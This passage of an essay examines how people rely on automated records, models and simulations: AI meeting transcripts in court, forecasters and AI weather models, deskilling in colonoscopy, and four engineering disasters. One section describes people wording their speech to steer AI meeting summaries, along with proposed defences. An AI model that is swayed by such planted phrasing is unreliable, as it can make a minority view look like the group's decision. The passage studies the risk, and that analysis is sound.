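In April 2026, a federal court in California refused to consider an automated transcript. Motel owners had accused the franchise company G6 of withholding their money, and the judge ordered the two sides to meet and narrow their dispute. They met on Microsoft Teams, where the transcription service Otter.ai recorded them. According to Saunders, nobody had started the recording or knew about it. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt* explains that the owners' side then filed what it called transcripts, arguing that they contained admissions by G6.

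In an order of 24 April, Judge Jennifer Thurston sealed the transcript and declined to consider it because "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". She did not find that the transcript was wrong, or that courts should never accept such records. Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2026) reports that the court still partly granted the owners' request to enforce an earlier order and told G6 to explain why it was not in contempt.

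Other American courts have treated automated records differently depending on their use. A Virginia court gives parties uncertified transcripts for information, but it cited transcription errors when it refused to release one from a custody trial to an outside writer (Reason, *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*). In December 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require that certified court reporters prepare transcripts of depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial). Lawyers are likely to use AI more as a result, according to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026).

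It is still unclear who has to prove that a recorder is reliable, and how. Berman, in *Use of an A.I. Recorder in Depositions*, asks whether anyone has tested the particular tool and knows its error rate. Office staff could ask the same questions before relying on a summary, but they have less reason to. The opposing side in court gains by challenging a bad transcript, whereas someone who challenges a summary at work usually gains nothing and is seen as difficult.

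A record can also protect someone with little power. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Ms Waninger, who left a video call while the assistant Fireflies.ai kept recording. It then sent her a transcript of what her colleagues said after she left, including the hope that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". In August 2026 she sued, alleging that she had lost her job because of her gender. The court has not yet ruled. Without the transcript, she might never have known about the remark, and any later dispute about it would have depended on her colleagues' memories.

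Human minutes are not a neutral standard either. In ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, a lawyer says that a company wants its minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like". A careful minute-taker would have caught Lena's "not", but might also have left out an argument that embarrassed the chairman.

### Speaking for the record

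Evron and Schneier argue that people will learn to speak so that the software captures their view. They compare this with search-engine optimisation, in which companies write web pages to rank higher in search results. Someone who wants to control the summary would speak early or when the topic changes, repeat short statements, and use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the summary's headings. One example is a speaker who says that what matters is "the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun".

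To support this argument, Evron and Schneier cite experiments in which position and wording affected what models selected, but they did not observe anyone doing this in a meeting. A researcher could easily test part of the argument by taking a real transcript, adding "the key takeaway is" to one person's remarks, and checking how often the summary changes. Finding out whether employees really speak this way would take longer, because it would require comparing the same teams' language before and after they adopted the software.

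The technique can be used honestly. If Lena had said, "Decision: no launch date until the training is finished," she would have helped both the software and her colleagues. But someone who knows the technique can also make a minority view look like the group's conclusion, and colleagues who have stopped listening closely won't notice. Evron and Schneier propose that software give less weight to repeated points and stock phrases, though this could also bury an important warning because someone repeated it.

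People may also say less when they are recorded. A lawyer who advises companies on these tools told Stoller about assistants that stay on a call after some people leave and then email everyone the transcript. Stoller advises employees to treat a recorded meeting more like a written document than a private conversation. This is sensible for avoiding lawsuits, but many good plans begin as half-formed suggestions such as "we could try March", and people who follow the advice may stop making them.

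### Correcting the record

Someone has to suspect that a summary is wrong before they can correct it. Saunders reports that Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers about AI tools in general. One common reason the workers gave for not checking the output was that the task seemed trivial, and the example given was a summary of meeting minutes.

Approval ratings don't solve this. Zhong and colleagues report that the share of positive ratings for Webex notes rose from about 69% to 81% over two months, but users can approve a summary without knowing what it omitted. Automatic scores can also hide errors, as they did in about a third of the comparisons with human judgements in the 2024 study by Kirstein and colleagues.

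Saunders suggests searching the transcript for a decision the team made and checking whether it appears in the summary, which takes about four minutes. This would catch many omissions but not the March error, because anyone who searched this transcript for "March" would find Ruth apparently saying "By then, OK" straight afterwards. Correcting a mistake that began in the transcript requires the recording or someone who remembers Lena's objection.

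The correction system in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* lets people fix a wrong name while the meeting is still going on. The software then has to find the words the correction applies to and change only those. It sometimes chose a passage on the right topic but attributed the words to the wrong person. The developers also used language models to simulate parts of their tests, so it is unclear how often busy people would interrupt a discussion to correct a name.

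A cheaper method, which needs no new software, is for Ruth to read out the decisions on the screen before the meeting ends and ask whether they are right. Lena would then hear "Launch in March" while she still remembered saying no, and before anyone had booked advertising.

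## Fieldwork, records and surveys from workplaces

Most of the experiments on advice, creativity and memory lasted minutes or hours. People at work use simulators and AI for years, which is long enough to lose a skill or to learn when a tool tends to go wrong. But researchers in workplaces can rarely decide who uses a tool or hold everything else constant, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

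### Architects, scientists and weapons designers

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, studied how designers, engineers and scientists took up simulation in the 1980s and again in the 2000s. Many of them feared that people who worked mostly on screens would lose their feel for real materials and the habit of doubting what they saw. In Turkle's *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), older scientists describe a younger generation as "drunk with code".

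*What Does Simulation Want?* describes an architect who checked every dimension when he drew a building by hand, but not when a computer produced the drawing. He felt it was presumptuous to check a machine that worked to hundredths of an inch. On one big project he typed in something wrong, and nobody noticed until the contractor had poured the foundation and begun framing. The contractor admitted that he used to check hand-drawn plans all the time but hadn't checked this one. Both men had confused precision with accuracy, so neither checked the drawing.

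A protein scientist in the same essay complained that her students clicked a button to convert their data and never opened the file to see whether it was full of zeros. She banned software that predicted protein structures automatically. When a student used it anyway, she made the student redo the work by hand, and the program's structure turned out to be wrong. She was right about that program, but such a ban can become outdated as software improves. Structure prediction later became so accurate that two developers of the AI system AlphaFold shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

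The weapons designers in Turkle's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* had the least chance to compare a simulation with real results. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so younger designers have seen explosions only on screens. One senior designer said he could verify his programs, but that "validation is the hard part". At Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, older scientists who had been hostile to simulation warmed to it once the laboratory began comparing weapons design to bridge building, arguing that engineers don't need to test a bridge before they build it. That comparison calls for caution, because London's Millennium Bridge swayed unexpectedly when it opened to pedestrians.

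These accounts show how checking can lapse in more detail than most experiments do, but not how often it lapses. *The value of simulation* (2010), Physics World's review of Turkle's book, complains that readers can't tell whether a remark reflects a serious problem that many designers report or one person's grievance, and that the book says little about the benefits. The first complaint matters more because Turkle chose to write about discontent. Hand-drawn plans also contained mistakes, and we can't tell from one bad foundation whether mistakes became more common.

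The worry about younger staff is even harder to test. Turkle found that attitudes did not divide neatly by age. Some older scientists defended software they couldn't inspect, and some younger weapons designers were eloquent critics of virtual reality. If a researcher gave everyone the same faulty simulation and the older engineers caught more errors, the reason might be their thirty extra years of practice rather than their training. To separate the two, someone would have had to test the older engineers when they were young.

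### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

Weather forecasters have worked with a simulator every day for decades. A conventional weather model starts from current conditions and solves the equations of the atmosphere to predict the weather. Forecasters compare its output, which they call guidance, with observations and other models before issuing their own forecast. Weather services keep both the guidance and the forecast, so anyone can later check which was closer to the actual weather.

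Leonard Snellman ran scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned of a "meteorological cancer", by which he meant that a forecaster could come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without once using his own knowledge. Forecasters had reason to do this, because managers usually criticised them for departing from the guidance and being wrong, but seldom praised them for departing from it and being right. Snellman also doubted that people who accepted the guidance on ordinary days could perform in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who never practise.

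His first evidence was weak. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years and then improved for two, but he admitted this could have other explanations. A programme his region started in December 1975 is more informative. Every week, headquarters calculated how much each office's rain forecasts improved on the guidance and ranked the offices.

It used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the guidance gives a 50% chance of rain and a forecaster raises it to 70%. The guidance scores 0.25 either way, while she scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Her change therefore improves her average score only if it rains on more than 60% of such days, so forecasters can't climb the ranking by disagreeing with the guidance at random.

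That winter the region's forecasters produced their best rain forecasts on record, and for the later parts of the forecast they improved on the guidance by more than ever before. These results cover only one winter, and Snellman, who wanted to keep people in forecasting, was reporting on his own region's programme. He also credited some of the top office's success to its satellite films. Still, a few months of weekly scores probably couldn't have restored skill lost over years, so it seems more likely that the forecasters still had the skill but had stopped bothering to use it.

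### What forecasters add to the model

Stern argues in *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts* that the decline Snellman predicted never came and that forecasts kept getting more accurate. The forecasts people received did improve, but so did the models, and a forecaster who only copied the models would also have issued better forecasts every year. The improvement therefore doesn't settle whether forecasters kept their skill.

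A fairer measure is how much forecasters improve on the guidance. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) give the most detailed figures in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, a study of the American centre where they worked. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compare the US National Hurricane Center's official hurricane forecasts with the models its forecasters use.

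| Forecast | Compared with | How the forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| General estimate, 1977 (Snellman) | Automated guidance | About 10% better |
| An inch or more of rain the next day, 1993–2012 (Novak and colleagues) | Two American models | 20–40% better |
| The same, 2008–2012 | The leading European model | 5–15% better |
| The same, 2012 | Several models combined and corrected for past errors | No significant difference |
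| Highest temperature 5–7 days ahead, 2012 | Many runs of the European model, averaged and corrected | Worse |
| Atlantic hurricane track, 12–72 hours ahead, 2025 (Cangialosi and colleagues) | Google DeepMind's AI model | Slightly worse |
| Rapid strengthening of Atlantic storms, 2023–2025 | Conventional and combined models | Better |

The rows use different scores, so the percentages cannot be read as a single trend. Comparing forecasters with one model also overstates their skill, because they see several models, and picking the best one on a given day will beat any single model even if the forecaster adds nothing. Novak and colleagues estimate that in 2012 the main American model would have needed about 13 years, at its usual rate of improvement, to match the forecasters on next-day rain. In 2001 the gap had been 14 years. Forecasters kept their lead over that model for a decade, but the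 lead disappeared when software combined the models and corrected their recurring errors.

Forecasters can lose their lead over a model without losing skill. Suppose a model's forecast of the day's high is off by four degrees on average because it leaves out a cold valley, and a forecaster who knows the valley cuts the error to three. If a newer model includes the valley and is off by three, she no longer improves on it, though she knows as much as before. To detect deskilling, a weather service would need to have forecasters sometimes work without models, and none of these records include such a test.

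In the records, the centre's forecasters still improved on an older form of temperature guidance. When they changed it only slightly, they improved it by about 5%. They rarely changed it by eight degrees Fahrenheit or more, but when they did, they usually moved it in the right direction and improved it by about 15%. Like Ana in the yes/no simulator example, they gained by choosing when to change the guidance. Novak and colleagues think it helped that the centre told forecasters to start from the best guidance and change it only when they were confident.

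Many small corrections don't need a person. Purcell describes a ten-week experiment held in autumn 2004, after Canadian meteorologists had complained about automated forecasts for several days ahead. Human changes could improve those forecasts slightly, but software could easily have made the same changes.

### AI weather models

AI weather models also start from current conditions, but they predict how those conditions will develop using patterns learned from decades of past weather, instead of solving the physical equations. The Hurricane Center began using them in live forecasting in 2025.

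It measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. For a storm's track, the baseline knows how past storms moved and what this one is doing now, but nothing else about the atmosphere. If the baseline's error is e_b and the forecast's error is e_f, then

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f)/e_b

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts missed a storm's position two days ahead by 53 nautical miles on average. This error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which must have been about 190 nautical miles. DeepMind's model did slightly better than the forecasters up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from two to five days ahead, in a season when the forecasters set records for accuracy.

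*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model still had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model and the official forecast across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, up to 6 September 2026. In October, most models' first forecasts had Hurricane Isaias heading for Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted landfall in the Florida Panhandle from the start. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the official forecast was better at predicting Isaias's strength.

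Forecasters would have predicted Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead slightly better in 2025 if they had copied the AI, but nobody could have known before the season which new model to copy. The European forecasting centre's AI model also beat the official track forecast that year, yet it showed essentially no skill at predicting storm strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Anyone who trusted its strength forecasts because its track forecasts were so good would have been badly wrong.

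Over 2023–2025 the official forecasts were also better than the models at catching rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. These storms are especially dangerous because people have less time to prepare. But AI models arrived only in 2025, so this advantage may not last.

The people who run a forecasting service can be slow to acknowledge that a model has become more accurate than they are. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That is true of Atlantic tracks in the Hurricane Center's three-year comparison, which leaves out DeepMind's model, but it is not true for 2025.

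### Why forecasters learn when to trust a model

Most people at work would benefit from the kind of feedback weather forecasters get. Forecasters learn the actual temperature the next day, whatever they predicted. A forecaster who rejects the model's 20 degrees and predicts 16 still finds out whether the model was right, while a factory planner who rejects a second packing line never does. A weather forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas a sales forecast can change how hard people sell. And a forecaster sees more results in a month than a planner who chooses one factory layout every two years will see in a career.

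Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, asked 50 forecasters how they knew whether a model was good. The forecasters' most important source was their own experience of comparing models with observations during shifts. Sixty percent of their written comments about model quality were negative. Several of the weaknesses they named, such as predicting winter nights that are too warm, also appear in the institute's reports or in earlier studies.

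The forecasters wanted to run an AI model alongside a conventional one for at least six to twelve months, through all kinds of weather, before trusting it in the same way. Few offices do anything like this before adopting a new tool. But forecasters can also be confident where feedback is poor. They were fairly sure that the models predict fog badly, although fog is one of the hardest things to check.

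The same limit applies to rare events. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, an unusually high share of its forecasts, and a forecaster on shift would have handled only some of them. So the good results from weather forecasting are mainly evidence about frequent decisions with quick, clear outcomes. Someone who uses simulated customers to choose a product name makes that decision infrequently and doesn't get a quick, clear outcome.

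### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor who misses a growth in a patient's bowel may not find out for years, if ever. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel.

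The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5.

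One strength of the study is that the clinics, as part of a trial, decided by date which examinations would use AI, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. But the study still compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, with or without AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

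With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. This makes it harder to explain the results by deskilling alone. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software made up for only half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the later doctors less time, either of which would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Clinics that never introduced AI could help decide between these explanations. If their detection rates stayed level over the same months, that would favour deskilling.

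Even a real drop in performance might not mean that doctors have lost ability. Doctors who have grown used to a marker on the screen may search less actively on days without one, much as Snellman's forecasters stopped using what they knew. If so, a reminder or a weekly score might restore their performance quickly, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need practice. Laboratory experiments, in which people did worse soon after losing their AI, also don't show whether people lost the skill or stopped using it.

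### A simulated graduation crowd

Emergency planners rarely see the event they plan for, so they can't learn from feedback as weather forecasters do. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe working for 16 months with five people responsible for emergency preparedness and crisis communication at a university. Together they developed a simulator in which a language model generates the actions and speech of each person in a crowd.

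The planners rejected the first version, which simulated 100 students passing on rumours online during a lockdown. They cared about rumours but couldn't check the result because they couldn't see the private messages people had sent in past emergencies. So the researchers switched to the annual graduation ceremony, where planners watch thousands of people leave a stadium every year. Each time the researchers showed them a version, the planners said what was missing, such as people who can't use stairs or volunteers who direct the crowd. Much of this had never come up in interviews, and the planners thought to mention it when they saw what the simulation got wrong.

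By April 2025 the researchers trusted a version with 3,000 simulated people enough to use recordings of it to train volunteers. In May they watched the real ceremony. More than half of those present were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to look for them. That version had included no families. The researchers found the omission by checking the simulation against a familiar event, but only after they had used it in training.

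In April, planners used an earlier version of the simulator to work out where volunteers should stand. The researchers then added families and scaled the crowd up to 13,000. The planners now saw a match between the simulated exit time and the roughly 20 minutes people usually take to leave, and one said this gave them "some baseline trust". They next simulated storms and bomb threats. Opening an unused exit cut the time to get 80% of the crowd out by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference.

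The researchers were more cautious than people often are when they adopt software, but their last step relies heavily on limited evidence. People leaving a ceremony may behave quite differently when they are frightened. The researchers had also watched the May ceremony before they rebuilt the simulator, so its match with an ordinary exit was partly the result of tuning. A harder test would have been to predict where the next year's crowd would get stuck and then check.

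The university adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies, and sent the third proposal, an extra exit, for a feasibility review. None of the three has been tested in an emergency. The study is good evidence of how these planners came to trust a simulator and how it changed their procedures. It can't show that the new procedures are safer, or that another team would check as carefully without researchers working alongside it for 16 months.

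### What workers say about their own thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers who used AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The workers also said their effort had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

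The survey asked about effort on particular tasks rather than ability, so it does not prove that AI weakens people's thinking, although news reports often present it that way. Someone who thinks less about a routine email may be saving her attention for a contract. The link with confidence could also come from the tasks themselves, because an easy task gives people good reason both to trust the AI and to think less. And since everyone answered only once, the answers can't show whether a person's judgement was better a year earlier.

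A much larger survey the same year, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), has similar limits. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. People have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, but the first figure groups someone who once skipped a check on a minor task with someone who never checks a budget. The survey also doesn't compare the second figure with the mistakes the same people made before they had AI.

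A deeper problem with self-reports is that people are poor judges of how a tool affects them. Most of the managers who planned production worse with a what-if model believed it had helped. A worker whose judgement has declined may not notice, because she would need that judgement to see it, while a colleague who worries about decline may have lost nothing. A survey could address this by including a short test of how well people find planted errors in a report without AI, and testing the same people again a year or two later. People who chose to use AI heavily might still differ from the rest in other ways, so an employer who wanted to know whether the tool caused any decline would have to introduce it to teams at different times, in random order.

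## Accident investigations in which a simulation was trusted or ignored

Surveys depend on workers to notice and admit their own mistakes, but accident investigators can read the drawings, emails and meeting transcripts, and often establish what people knew before they made a decision. In two of the four accidents below, engineers followed a stress simulation that was wrong, and in the other two they disregarded a simulation's warning.

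### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 25 metres to the arena floor at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, after heavy snow. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. The roof, which measured 91 by 110 metres, was a space frame, a lattice of steel bars. To save money, its engineers had departed from standard practice in five ways, and they used computer analysis that was advanced for its time to verify that the design was safe.

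*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the 1978 report by Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), the firm hired to find the cause of the collapse. The computer model of the roof included the main bars of the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals between them, but left out the smaller bars meant to brace the top layer. It also applied the roof's weight only where the main bars met, although some posts pressed on the middle of a bar. LZA concluded that the designer would have seen the problem if the model had included these details.

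Bracing matters because a slim bar under compression can buckle, bowing sideways like a ruler pressed at both ends. By the textbook formula, a bar with unsupported length L buckles at a load of

P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section. The design called for support every 4.57 metres, but the outer bars of the top layer had it only every 9.14 metres. Doubling L divides the buckling load by four. LZA found the outer bars on the east and west sides overloaded by 852%.

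The engineers had several chances to discover this. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told them that some of its joints had moved too far. Once the frame was in place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. The engineers said such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then struggled to fit panels to the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay.

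The measured sag was in effect a validation test, and the analysis failed it. The engineers over-relied on the computer in the strict sense, because they had better evidence and still kept to its result. The project also lost two safeguards when the construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to oversee the work, calling it a waste of money, and the city skipped the outside review it usually required for large projects.

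Investigators still disagree about how the roof gave way. Loomis, Loomis and Loomis compared their analysis with the wreckage, the snow load and the sag during construction, and concluded that the bars had probably twisted rather than bowed. As with the Millennium Bridge, more than one model could account for the failure, though both investigations blamed the design.

### The Sleipner A platform

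Sleipner A was a concrete base, 110 metres high, for a North Sea gas platform. On 23 August 1991 its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger so that the deck could float into place above it. A wall cracked and water rushed in. The 22 people on board escaped, and the base sank within 18 minutes. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

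The base consisted of 24 large hollow cells. The small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, filled with seawater, and the tricell walls had to hold this water back. The designers calculated the forces with a stress simulation. The computers of the time could divide the structure only into fairly large blocks, and some of the blocks in the tricells had skewed shapes.

The simulation underestimated the shear force (the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next) at the ends of the tricell walls. The underestimate was 43% according to Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), 45% according to NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), and 47% according to a text attributed to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. At 45%, the real force was about 1.8 times the calculated one.

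The design rules also overestimated the wall's strength. According to Collins and colleagues, the wall needed to withstand 105 metres of water, the planned 70 metres multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. The rules implied that it would fail at 120 metres, but it failed at about 65.

NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, later showed that anyone could work out the shear force by hand. Water presses evenly along the wall and each end carries half the load, so the force at each end is

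V = pL/2

where p is the water pressure and L is the length of the wall. In NAFEMS's simplified version, L is 5 metres. At a depth of 65 metres the pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end carries about 1,600 kilonewtons for every metre of the wall's height, roughly the weight of 165 tonnes. When NAFEMS ran a computer model with skewed blocks like the original ones, the force at the end of the wall was out by about 62%.

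The designers did make checks by hand, but they chose where to check using the software's results, which the checks were supposed to test. The software tested several thousand places on the structure under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones. It missed the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the force and overestimated the strength there.

Wackers, who interviewed the engineers and read internal reports, argues that they made no error by the standards they had at the time. An outside reviewer questioned the irregular blocks, and two consultants went through all of them. According to a software handbook, results were generally good for skew angles up to 45 degrees, and the angles in the tricells were 13 and 26 degrees. An earlier platform had used similar blocks elsewhere in its structure, and all eleven of the company's earlier platforms of this type had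 succeeded. This is a good defence of the engineers, but "no error" goes too far because the calculated force was out by almost half.

### Columbia and the Crater program

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage. One of them ran Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat.

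The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, explains the equation in its report. If the speed and the materials stay the same, the predicted depth is proportional to

d × (L/d)^0.45

where d is the width of the debris and L its length. The largest cylinders in the tests behind Crater were 3/8 of an inch wide and 3 inches long. The engineers represented the foam as a cylinder 6 inches wide and 20 inches long, which makes the predicted depth about 11 times as great. Nobody had tested whether the equation holds at that size. By volume, the tests had gone up to 3 cubic inches, a little more than a golf ball, while the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 20 litres.

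Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the thickness of the tile, which could let hot gas reach the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result because the equation ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile and because, in tests, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred. But those tests had used small projectiles. The engineers knew they were using Crater far outside its range of validity, yet they assumed it would still overestimate the damage.

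The engineers made a similar judgement about the front edge of the wing, which had carbon panels instead of tiles. A separate formula, based on tests with ice, indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam struck the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that it would not break through even at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this conclusion, but nobody analysed it further. The foam had breached the front edge, according to the board's summary published by Spaceflight Now.

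On 24 January the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who ran the room where staff evaluated problems during the mission. They stressed the uncertainties, including the use of Crater on such a large piece of debris, but said their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later he gave the mission's managers a spoken summary without the engineers' charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. Like the regional director with her slide, the managers received the conclusion without most of what it depended on, and they asked no technical questions.

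The simulation may not have affected the decision much. Managers had said on 17 January, before any analysis, that the strike was not a safety problem. Engineers wanted military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit, but a manager said that NASA would ask for this only if the need was "mandatory". The engineers needed the photographs to show that it was.

### The Deepwater Horizon cement job

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Less than a day earlier, workers had pumped cement around the steel pipe at the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. If the pipe lies too close to one side of the hole, the cement can leave a channel of drilling mud there, and gas can rise through it. Crews therefore fit devices called centralizers to hold the pipe in the middle.

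Jesse Gagliano, an engineer at the cement contractor Halliburton, simulated the job several times. The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the national commission on the spill gives the results.

| Date in April | What the simulation assumed | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | A well-centred pipe and a smooth hole | No significant channels |
| 15 | Measured hole, 6 centralizers | Channels |
| 15 | 10 centralizers | Fewer channels, but still significant |
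| 15 | 21 centralizers | Fewer still |
| 18 | 7 centralizers | Channels and "SEVERE" gas flow potential |

BP at first acted on the simulation. Gregg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, ordered 15 more centralizers and wrote that the team needed to be "consistent with honoring the model". A helicopter delivered them the next morning. But their fastening collars were separate parts, and John Guide, who led the wells team, feared that the collars would come loose and jam the pipe on its way down. Installing the centralizers would also take ten hours. Guide cancelled the change, and Walz agreed.

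Another BP engineer, who didn't know that more centralizers had been ordered, had already written in an email headed *RE: OptiCem Report* that it was too late to get any. He added that the hole was vertical, so "hopefully the pipe stays centralized due to gravity" (Morel, 2010).

Gagliano learned of the reversal from a colleague on the rig and ran the simulation again. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) notes that a similar report three days earlier had rated the gas problem as minor. Gagliano attached the new report to an email on the evening of 18 April and discussed the channels with Walz the next morning. Walz spoke to Guide, and BP went ahead with six centralizers.

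It is unclear whether this was under-reliance, because the simulation that gave the warning had incorrect inputs. Gagliano had entered seven centralizers instead of six, spaced them evenly when BP had not, and used the wrong pressure for the rock around the well. The chief counsel's team could not tell whether correct inputs would have removed the warning. Halliburton said they would not, but never supplied a corrected simulation, and the team inferred that the results did not favour Halliburton.

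The team also could not determine why the cement had failed. It thought the gas had probably come up inside the pipe, through the cement at the bottom. Poor centring may not have affected that cement. The team concluded that using six centralizers had increased the risk of failure. It rejected both Halliburton's claim that this caused the failure and BP's claim that it probably played no part.

People at both companies thought that, at worst, using too few centralizers would mean repairing the cement later. They worried mainly that heavy fluid would crack the rock and leak away. BP had technicians on the rig who could measure the quality of the cement, but planned to use them only if fluid leaked. No fluid leaked, so BP sent them home, which probably saved about eight hours.

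### The four cases compared

Columbia has two rows because the engineers used different formulas for the tiles and the front edge of the wing.

| Case | Was the simulation right? | Was it within its range of validity? | Was there contrary evidence? | Did people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | No | Doubtful, since the roof was unusual and the model left out bracing | Yes, twice the predicted sag | Yes |
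| Sleipner A | No, force 43–47% too low | No, though the engineers had reasons to think so | Weak, a reviewer's doubts about block shapes | Yes |
| Columbia, tiles | Unknown, since the fatal damage was elsewhere | No, foam 400 times too large | Weak, small tests in which Crater exaggerated | No |
| Columbia, wing edge | It warned of a breach, which happened | No, based on tests with ice | Weak, foam is less dense than ice | No |
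| Deepwater Horizon | Unknown | Unclear, some inputs were wrong | Weak, a vertical hole | At first, then no |

In three of the cases, an observation could have settled much of the doubt. Hartford's engineers had such an observation but explained it away, NASA's managers declined to get photographs, and BP sent home the technicians who could have made one. A more detailed simulation might also have helped, but it would have taken longer and left people arguing about its inputs.

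BP's engineers also used the simulation selectively. They relied on the 14 April run, which assumed a well-centred pipe, to choose the pipe's design. Later runs showed that centring the pipe required extra centralizers, but the engineers kept the design and dropped the extra ones. A count of how often BP followed the simulation would not show this selective use.

### Why accidents can't give a failure rate

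Investigations can trace how a warning gets taken less seriously as it passes from engineers to managers, which no short experiment would show. But they can't show how often simulations mislead people, because nobody investigates a roof that stays up or a wall that an engineer thickened because of a simulation. If BP had fitted all 21 centralizers and the well had held, nobody would know whether the simulation had prevented a disaster.

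Past successes are also weak evidence of safety. Norwegian Contractors had built eleven earlier platforms without a loss, which gave it reason for confidence but could not establish that its methods were safe. Even if each platform had a one in ten chance of failing, a company would have a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of the same record.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 roofs in 10,000 have a fatal flaw, and that all 10 sag twice as much as predicted, as do 1% of the sound roofs. About 110 roofs would then sag too much, and 100 of them would be safe. An engineer who dismissed the sag as harmless would be right ten times out of eleven. Her mistake would be to skip a check that takes a few days when thousands of people face a one-in-eleven chance of a collapse.

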